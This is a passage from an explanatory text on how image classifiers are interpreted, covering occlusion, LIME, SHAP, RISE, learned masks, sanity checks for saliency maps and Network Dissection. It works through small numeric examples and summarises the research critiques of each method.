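Covering a region and running the network again tests directly whether the region affects the classification. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, this probability dropped sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most.

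Covering parts of the image with a moving square requires no access to the network's weights or gradients, but the network must run once for each position of the square. A square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The method also changes only one place in the image at a time.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa, divided into three segments, and a network gives these scores for "cat" when only some of them are visible:

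```
visible segments      cat score
none                  0
face                  6
body                  3
sofa                  0
face, body            6
face, sofa            9
body, sofa            6
face, body, sofa      9
```

The body adds nothing once the face is visible, and the sofa adds 3 to the score if any part of the cat is visible. Covering one segment at a time lowers the score by 3 for the face, 0 for the body and 3 for the sofa. The face therefore looks no more important than the sofa, and the body looks irrelevant for the same reason each ear did in the previous section.

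### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, covers several segments at once. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out a random selection of them thousands of times. It then fits a linear formula to the network's outputs:

*estimated score* = *constant* + *the sum of the values of all visible segments*

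Images in which most segments are still visible count more in the fit, because the formula only has to hold near the original photograph. LIME also gives values to only a limited number of segments, for example ten, so that a person can understand the result.

Three segments give only eight images, so all of them can be used. If they all count equally, the best-fitting values are 5.25 for the face and 2.25 each for the body and the sofa. The face now clearly comes first. But the values add up to 9.75, while the actual score is 9, which illustrates the limit that Ancona and colleagues proved for such sums.

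Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure how well the formula fits and show this to the user. They also mention a limit of every method in this group. If a classifier labels a picture "retro" because of its sepia tint, covering segments can't reveal the reason, because the tint is everywhere. Computing explanations was also slow, taking about ten minutes for one Inception output in 2016.

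### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took up the method from economics that the previous section compared with Integrated Gradients, and called their version SHAP. The three segments of the cat photograph can appear in six orders, and each number shows how much a segment raises the score when it appears:

| Order of appearance | Face | Body | Sofa |
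|---|---|---|---|
| Face, body, sofa | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Face, sofa, body | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Body, face, sofa | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Body, sofa, face | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sofa, face, body | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa, body, face | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5** | **2** | **2** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 9. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only values of this additive kind with three properties: they add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

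They also found that LIME produces Shapley values if its fit weights the images differently. For three segments, the six partly covered images count equally, and the formula must match the network exactly for the untouched photograph and the fully covered one. The best fit then gives the segments values of 5, 2 and 2.

Fifty segments would require about a million billion images, so SHAP uses a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee define the score for a partly visible photograph as the average output over all the ways the hidden part could look, given the visible part. This average is hard to compute, so they suggest treating the parts as independent of one another. That assumption is wrong for photographs, since it would allow the lower half of a fire engine to fill the space below a cat's face.

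### Random masks

Segments may not match the regions that affect the network's prediction. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks instead. To make each mask, it generates a 7x7 grid in which each cell is visible or black with equal probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. It then multiplies the photograph by the mask and records the class probability. The researchers used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. If we ignore the soft edges, a pixel's value in the saliency map is the mean prediction when that pixel is included, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it.

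For the cat on the sofa, this mean is 7.5 for the face and 6 for both the body and the sofa. A piece of wall that never affects the score would get 4.875, the average of all eight scores. So a high value in a RISE map does not by itself mean that a pixel contributed to the score, and only differences within the map are informative.

RISE helped explain why ResNet-50 found a cow in a photograph of sheep. The evidence for "cow" came from the only black sheep, possibly because the training set contained few black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues also removed pixels from images, starting with those each method's map ranked most important, and measured the average probability of the class as they did so. Lower is better, and on ResNet-50 the averages were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding square. The test probably favours RISE somewhat, because it sets pixels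 to black, as RISE does when it makes its maps.

### Learned masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the best mask instead of averaging over random ones. Unlike LIME and RISE, their method needs gradients, because it improves the mask step by step. It looks for the mask that minimises

λ x *covered area* + *class score of the covered image*

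If each covered segment adds a penalty of 2 to the score, leaving the cat photograph uncovered gives 9, covering the face gives 2 + 6 = 8, and covering the face and the body gives 4 + 0 = 4. The last total is the lowest, so the mask covers the whole cat. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the opposite search, for the smallest visible area that preserves the score. If each visible segment subtracts 2 from the score, the best choice is to keep the face and the sofa, which gives 9 - 4 = 5. Both answers are correct, because hiding the cat removes all the evidence and the face and the sofa together are enough for the full score.

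In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then covered each by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the probability more. They also looked through the training images for this class, where spoons seemed more common than jars.

A search for masks that lower a classifier's score can find ones that exploit quirks of the network. One early mask had swirls around the rim of a cup, and another had sharp-edged shapes in the sky instead of covering the pole it was supposed to remove. Both lowered the scores, much as an adversarial example does. Fong and Vedaldi made such masks less likely by using a coarse, smooth mask, shifting it randomly during the search, and blurring the image instead of painting over it.

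### The effect of the cover itself

With all of these covering methods, the score may drop because of the cover itself rather than the loss of what it hides, a weakness Sundararajan and colleagues also saw in deleting pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces a case in which a classifier labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" after random squares were removed.

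*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels shifts a convolutional network's outputs towards unrelated classes. As a result, when LIME used black fills on such a network, its explanations were inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

Different methods use different fills. According to *REVEX* (2024), which applies such methods to video, RISE uses black, the sliding square is grey, LIME uses the average colour of each region, and Fong and Vedaldi use blur. The edge filter from the first section shows how much this choice can matter. Take a single row of it, with weights of -1, 0 and 1, and a unit that gives the filter's largest result in a row of seven pixels. One row contains a bright whisker and the other only wall, and a cover hides the middle three pixels:

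| Cover | Row with whisker | Response | Row of wall | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 1 1 9 1 1 1 | 8 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Grey | 1 1 5 5 5 1 1 | 4 | 1 1 5 5 5 1 1 | 4 |
| Blur | 1 1 3.7 3.7 3.7 1 1 | 2.7 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Inpainting | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 |

Inpainting means filling the hole with something that fits its surroundings, here more wall. Covering the whisker lowers the response by 4 with grey, 5.3 with blur and 8 with inpainting. A grey cover on the bare wall also creates an edge, which raises the response there from 0 to 4, so a map made with grey covers would count the wall as evidence against the whisker.

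Researchers disagree about which fill is best. Fong and Vedaldi prefer blur because noise and constant colours more easily create misleading edges. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring a small region often doesn't lower the score, since a good classifier can use the surroundings and the faint shapes that remain to infer what was blurred. *IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, also notes that blur obscures information without eliminating it. LIME's average colours have a similar problem. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring segments and found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than using one fixed colour for all segments. The difference grew with the number of segments, because small segments are already nearly uniform.

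A generative model can fill removed regions more naturally. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used such a model to generate content that plausibly fit the rest of the picture, and reported more compact maps with fewer artefacts. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an inpainting model to three existing methods and reported that all three located objects more accurately and depended less on their settings.

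Natural fills also change what the map measures. If a cat's face is removed but its body is still visible, a good inpainting model may well paint another cat's face in the hole. The score then hardly changes, so the map shows the face as unimportant, although the same face might be the brightest part of a map made with a grey fill. The inpainted map measures what this particular face adds to what one could already guess from the body, while the grey map measures the effect of having no face. Anyone who publishes such a map should therefore state the fill, and it seems sensible to trust a bright region more if it appears with several fills.

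### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known use of such a map, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used only 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

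They then showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, and then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow:

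| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The shortcut was also very easy to find, because the snow filled a large, connected part of the picture and was easy to name.

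Selvaraju and colleagues describe a gender bias that nobody had planted. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached 82% accuracy on a test set. Grad-CAM showed that the network was using faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. This example is the more convincing one because the improvement supports the diagnosis independently of how the map looked.

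*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes another unplanned shortcut, in the PASCAL VOC photo collection. Many of its horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and classifiers learned to use the tag to recognise horses. The organisers and participants of the associated competition had overlooked this for years. A single heat map centred on the tag can be enough to make researchers suspect the shortcut, and they can then test for it by removing the tag.

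### Use in 2025 and 2026

Grad-CAM has largely replaced class activation mapping, since it works without changes to the network and gives nearly the same map on networks where both can be used. It needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it is probably still the usual first choice for convolutional networks. On a vision transformer, users first have to arrange the patch results in a grid, and the choice of layer matters more.

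The covering methods that need only a model's outputs are easier to apply to newer models. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), which is about programs that locate objects, presents RISE as applicable to any vision model. Petsiuk and colleagues had already used it on a program that writes captions, by measuring how each mask changed the probability of a word such as "horse". This also works for a current model that describes images, provided its operator discloses word probabilities and the user can run it thousands of times.

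*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls Shapley values one of the most popular approaches to explainability in machine learning. That popularity probably comes more from their use on tables of data, where a feature such as a person's age has a clear meaning, than from their use on photographs. LIME and learned masks can still be applied to new classifiers, but the results depend just as much as before on what fills the covered parts of the image.

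Vision transformers can partly avoid that dependence. They process an image as a list of patches, so one can drop the hidden patches from the list instead of painting over them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that this substantially reduces the bias. Some bias may remain, because the positions of the other patches still reveal the shape of the removed area.

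## Whether a saliency map reflects the model

People who compare saliency maps by eye will probably prefer the one that outlines the object in the image most neatly, regardless of how the network classified it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a less subjective test, in which researchers deliberately damage the network and check whether the map changes. If the map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it can't explain what the network had learned. The test seemed to rule out some popular methods, but researchers have since argued about how much it proves.

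### Randomising the weights

The gradient map of a linear classifier with the score *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* consists of *w₁* and *w₂*, so changing the weights changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this is also true of deep networks. They replaced the weights of an Inception V3 trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layer that computes the class scores and working back towards the pixels, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others unchanged, and repeated the tests on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes).

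They used several measures to compare the maps before and after. Rank correlation sorts each map's pixels by value and is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their average, contrast and pattern. As a check, the researchers compared gradient maps with random noise, and all the measures were within 0.002 of zero.

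Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights changed. Guided backpropagation maps did not change on any network or dataset tested, and neither did guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. For one network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights.

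Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but its result is less clear than this suggests. On Inception V3, its maps stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as guided backpropagation's did. Grad-CAM maps consist of a few smooth blobs, which may keep SSIM high.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A row of six pixels with a bright stroke on a black background shows how both can happen:

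```
pixel values         0   0    8   9   0   0

trained gradients    1  -2    3   2  -1   1
times input          0   0   24  18   0   0

random gradients    -2   1   -2   1   3  -1
times input          0   0  -16   9   0   0
```

The black pixels have a value of zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, and the stroke stands out in both maps. The rank correlation between the two products is 1 for absolute values and -0.2 when the signs are kept. In a similar experiment, Adebayo and colleagues kept the input, replaced the gradient with random numbers, and found that the input's structure dominated the product.

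*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports a reply by Sundararajan and Taly that Integrated Gradients passes the randomization check if one compares the signed values. That seems numerically right, but someone looking at a map of absolute values would still see a bird and have no reason to suspect that the network was random.

### Shuffling the labels

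The other test by Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffles the labels of the training images instead of changing the weights. They trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until the networks' answers matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising the images, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues then compared their saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

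Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into more separate pieces. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still had positive values over most of the digit, so they would look plausible to someone who did not know about the labels. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, many values changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained.

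This test is harder to interpret than the one with random weights. A network that memorises digits must still use their strokes to tell them apart, because the rest of the image is black. A faithful map for it might therefore highlight the digit as well.

### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. People usually expect the evidence to be at an object's edges, so they can easily mistake such a picture for an explanation.

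They explain the resemblance with a network that has a single filter, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Take a row of pixels with one edge and a filter with the arbitrary weights 2, -3 and 0.5:

```
pixels      1  1  1   1    9  9  9  9
gradient    0  0  2  -3  0.5  0  0  0
```

The filter's result is -0.5 where it covers only dark pixels and -4.5 where it covers only bright ones. The ReLU turns both into 0, so these areas have no gradient. The only positive result, 3.5, occurs at the edge, where the filter covers two dark pixels and one bright one. The gradient map therefore marks the edge even though the filter has learned nothing. With other weights the flat areas may also have a gradient, but it is uniform within each area, so an edge still tends to stand out.

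Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same happens in networks with many layers. SmoothGrad provides some evidence for this. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, its maps change a lot when the weights are random, but they come to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than complete noise.

### What stays intact when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues noticed that the randomisation test disagreed with another kind of test. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 patches of each photograph with the highest values in a map, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy, and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three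 in the randomisation test.

Part of the reason is that noise does well in the randomisation test. SSIM contains the factor

(2 x *covariance* + *C*) / (*variance of map A* + *variance of map B* + *C*)

where *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and so, nearly, is the factor. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise statistically, so some of their success in the test may come from this.

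The randomisation also has a limited effect at first, because the lower layers still work. If they do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after. Binder and colleagues saw this in a VGG-16 after randomising the layers above the twelfth. In a ResNet, the connections that carry each block's input past the block also survive. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a 34-layer ResNet, the class scores before and after still correlated significantly, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

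Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit receives an activation of 10 from the cat's face and 1 from the wall, and both weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. If the face contributes positively, the wall contributes at least as much only when its weight is at least ten times as large, which happens about 3% of the time. So the face usually remains prominent in the map, even though the layers above it no longer compute anything useful.

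Despite these arguments, a map that stays the same when every layer is random, as in the X-ray example, still fails the test. The arguments do show that a larger change in the map is not always better. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but not which of two responsive methods is more faithful.

They concede that their own test with blurred patches shares the weaknesses of other methods that cover parts of an image. Blurring also removes mainly edges and fine texture, so it may favour methods that highlight edges.

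### Tasks with a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that trained and random networks produce similar maps because of the images used in the tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network shows the digit. A random network also responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, so the two maps are similar even if the method is perfect. Many ImageNet photographs have a single object in the middle, which could have a similar effect.

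They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer lies in only one part of the picture. In one task, some digits had a rectangle or circle added next to them. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In a harder task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only objects from a list of five, which included the espresso, counted for the label, and their position varied. An 18-layer ResNet reached about 77% accuracy, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

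In such a task the researchers know which object an accurate network uses, because it can't be accurate without using the relevant one. For a network trained on the task, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced maps that highlighted the espresso and not the baboon. For a random network, and for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the maps highlighted both.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. However, Yona and Greenfeld present example maps without scores, so a reader can't tell how often the method succeeds. The planted truth also identifies only the correct half of the picture, not which part of the cup the network uses, so a method might find the right half while getting everything within it wrong. Finally, the result doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph of one cat, because its guided backpropagation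 map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

### Revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the randomisation test in two ways. They averaged each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing them, so that noise in the maps counted for less. They also randomised the network from the bottom up, starting with the layers nearest the pixels. With the averaging, the maps from before and after randomisation became much more similar for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, while their similarity hardly changed for guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet, so noise explains some of the original differences but not most of them.

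The efficient version does not compare two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complicated each map is and computes

*score* = (*complexity with random weights* - *complexity with trained weights*) / *complexity with trained weights*

The complexity is the entropy of the map's values, which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread evenly. It is the sum of -*p* ln *p* over bins of values, where *p* is the share of pixels in a bin. If a map of eight pixels has six in one bin and two in another, its entropy is 0.56. If the map for the random network has two pixels in each of four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and the score is 1.47.

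On this test, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original order. None of the ten methods ranked first in all four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues also included a map of random numbers, which should rank last. It ranked lower than in the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad did slightly worse in some settings.

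The efficient version is also flawed, because a method gets a high score if it draws a simple map for the trained network and a complicated one for the random network, even if the simple map marks the wrong place. Hedström and colleagues measured how consistent the tests were when the images or weights were disturbed, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the revised ones between 0.53 and 0.74. One of the revised tests had the highest score in all 16 comparisons, though often by less than the margin of error.

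### What passing establishes

The maps from all ten methods in the 2024 comparison changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten methods pass the test if it is treated as a yes-or-no question. Passing is necessary for a faithful map but far from sufficient. A method that computed a gradient map and then shifted it 50 pixels to the left would produce maps that change with the weights just as much as the originals, but they would all highlight the wrong place.

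Failing this check is more informative than passing it, but only about the combination the researchers tested. If a map of this photograph looks the same for a trained and a random network, nobody can use it to find out what the trained network learned, even if the method works on other tasks. Anyone with a copy of the network can run the check in a few minutes, and it seems worth doing before relying on a map.

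### Shifting every input

One can also test a saliency method by keeping the network's behaviour the same and checking that the map stays the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) did this by changing the numbers that represent brightness. They trained a network on MNIST with black as 0 and white as 1. They then made a copy for images in which black is -1 and white is 0, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to compensate. The two networks have identical weights and give identical outputs for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy.

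For a unit with a weight of 2 and a single white pixel, the calculation looks like this:

| | Pixel | Constant | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shifted | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps. Integrated Gradients gave the same maps when the baseline was black, which is 0 for one network and -1 for the other. The researchers then added a picture of a checkered box to every image instead of a constant brightness, again with adjusted constants. Integrated Gradients then gave different maps with every baseline they tried, and the checkered pattern appeared in the map of a digit, though it had no effect on the network's output.

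For Integrated Gradients, this is a version of the baseline problem. If the user adds the same checkered box to the baseline, the path from baseline to image passes through equivalent points and the map stays the same. A baseline of zero has no fixed meaning. Many programs subtract the average image before classifying, so zero represents that average rather than black, and a user who doesn't know this will misread the map.

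Guided backpropagation passes this test easily, although it did worst in the test with random weights. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the pass to the two networks having the same weights, so passing is little evidence that the map is right.

### Small changes to the photograph

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to a photograph that a person can't see and that alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. Their search resembles the one for adversarial examples, but it maximises the difference between the old and new maps instead of the score of a wrong class. One variant reduces the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the map in a region the attacker chooses.

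They applied this to 512 ImageNet photographs that the small network SqueezeNet classified correctly, with up to 300 steps per image, and to a collection of smaller pictures. The maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT could all change dramatically while the label stayed the same. In their examples, the bright area moved from the object to places a person would not consider important.

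The attack matters if somebody has a reason to deceive the reader of a map, for instance to draw a doctor's attention to the wrong part of a scan. It doesn't necessarily show that the maps are unfaithful, because a correct map can change completely when the input changes only slightly. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two inputs. For the inputs 5 and 4.9, the gradient is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. For 4.9 and 5, the gradients swap, although the output is still 5, and both maps are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves attribute the fragility to the many places where a network's gradient changes direction abruptly. The map may therefore reflect a real property of the network, but it is still a poor guide to what the network does with photographs that look the same.

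### Removing pixels and retraining

When a test covers the pixels that a saliency map marks as most important, the score may fall because the image looks strange, as the previous section described. In 2018, Hooker and three others who had worked on the constant-shift study proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, which also removes the pixels from the training images and trains a new network on the result. Because the new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in its accuracy probably means that those pixels contained information needed for the classification. Many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels, but certain ways of combining maps from several noisy copies of an image did better.

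Although retraining solves one problem, it produces a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose the original network recognises cats only by their left ear. A faithful map marks the left ear, so the test removes that ear from every picture. The new network learns to use the right ear and is just as accurate, so the faithful map gets a bad score. The test therefore measures whether a map finds information that is hard to replace, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

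### An impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some maps cannot reliably show what happens to the score if a pixel changes a little, though people often use them for this. The result covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Complete means that the values add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's score. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's value depends only on its own function.

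The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the pixel must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the possible networks must include functions that behave in any given way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of a reasonable size meet this second condition.

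Four networks with one input are enough to see the argument. The pixel's value is 1 and the baseline is 0, where every network gives 0:

| Network | Output at 1 | Value in the map | Effect of raising the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 per unit throughout | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| Rises by 2 per unit up to 0.75, then falls by 2 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| Rises by 2 per unit up to 0.5, then stays level | 1 | 1 | None |
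| Falls by 1 per unit up to 0.5, then rises by 1 | 0 | 0 | Rises |

With a single input, completeness alone fixes the map's value as the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The first three networks therefore get the same value, though they react to a small change in three different ways. The fourth gets a value of zero, although it is sensitive to the pixel. Suppose a user who sees the value 1 guesses "rises" 70% of the time. The guess is right 70% of the time for the first network and 30% of the time for the second. The two rates add up to 1 under any rule the user adopts, as they would for a coin toss. The theorem extends this result to any number of pixels. For any two behaviours near the photograph, there are two networks that show those behaviours and get the same value.

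This result, like the proof about optimised images by Geirhos and colleagues, describes the worst case, and saliency maps might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, *axⁿ* - *x* with *a* drawn from a bell curve, they prove that under certain conditions the sign of the map's value is wrong for at least a quarter of the curves.

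They also tested networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each of 20 images, they varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the map predicted the effect. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The image experiment is perhaps too strict, since hardly anyone reads a saliency map one pixel at a time, but the theorem also covers groups of pixels.

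The result is easy to overstate. The third network in the table is saturated, and Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to give an input in this situation a value of 1. That value correctly describes how the score differs from the baseline's. It is a mistake to read it as the effect of a small change to the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew conclusions from Shapley values in roughly this way.

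If the network is linear, most methods describe it correctly. For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient correctly describes how the output changes. For larger changes, a user can alter the pixels and run the network again as often as necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to 5% changes with a probability of over 90% and no false alarms. This assumes that the output can't change faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the user needs to have a particular region in mind.

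### No agreed ranking

The comparison between plain gradients and guided backpropagation appears in most of these studies, and its outcome depends on the test:

| Test | Which does better |
|---|---|
| Random weights, Adebayo and colleagues | Plain gradients |
| Constant shift, Kindermans and colleagues | No difference |
| Tasks with a planted answer, Yona and Greenfeld | No clear difference |
| Blurred patches, Binder and colleagues | Guided backpropagation |
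| Rise in complexity, Hedström and colleagues | Guided backpropagation |

It makes sense that the tests disagree, because they measure different things. Sensitivity to the weights matters to someone looking for a fault in training, while the blurred patches matter to someone who wants to know which regions affect one photograph's label. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the purpose first, then choosing a method that serves it directly. Covering the sofa cushion in a few hundred photographs, with several fills, is probably a better way to find out whether a network relies on it than looking for the method with the best average score.

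## Labelling units from a fixed list of concepts

A saliency map shows which parts of a photograph the network relied on, but not what it found there. Top-activating images and feature visualisations can show what a unit responds to, but a person still has to look at the pictures and name it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this step. It used photographs in which people had already outlined concepts such as cats, wheels and grass, and labelled each unit with the concept that best overlapped its activation maps. The overlap gives each label a score, which also allowed researchers to test whether single units are worth labelling.

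### Broden and the overlap score

The concepts come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues put together from five existing collections:

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

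These categories add up to 1,376 concepts, but the researchers give the total as 1,197, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program assigned the colour labels. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method labels a unit in four steps:

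1. Run all Broden images through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the entries in these maps exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image by interpolating between the entries, and keep the regions above the threshold.
4. Compare these regions with the regions of every concept, using a score called intersection over union, or IoU:

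*IoU* = *pixels that belong to both the unit's regions and the concept's* / *pixels that belong to at least one of them*

Both pixel counts are sums over all images in the dataset that have at least one label of the concept's category. The unit gets the label with the highest score if that score is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues call such a unit a detector for the concept.

Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, cats cover 5,000, and the overlap is 300. The union is 1,000 + 5,000 - 300 = 5,700 pixels, so the score is 300/5,700 = 0.053. That is high enough for the unit to be labelled a cat detector, although 70% of the pixels in its regions show something other than a cat and 94% of the cat pixels lie outside its regions.

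### What a score above 0.04 means

The threshold is more reasonable than the example suggests, because a score near 1 is usually impossible. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the dataset has 200,000 pixels, and cats cover 5,000 of them, or 2.5%. Even if all of the unit's regions lay on cats, the score would be only 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. If the regions lay in random places, about 25 pixels would overlap with cats, for a score of 0.004. The unit's overlap of 300 pixels is twelve times that of random regions, and 231 pixels would have been enough for the label.

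Different units can also get the same score. If the concept were rare and covered only 100 pixels, an overlap of 55 would give 55/1,045, which is again 0.053. The unit's regions would cover more than half of the concept, but almost 95% of their area would show something else. Because the unit's regions cover only 0.5% of the pixels, the score can't reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than about 12.5%.

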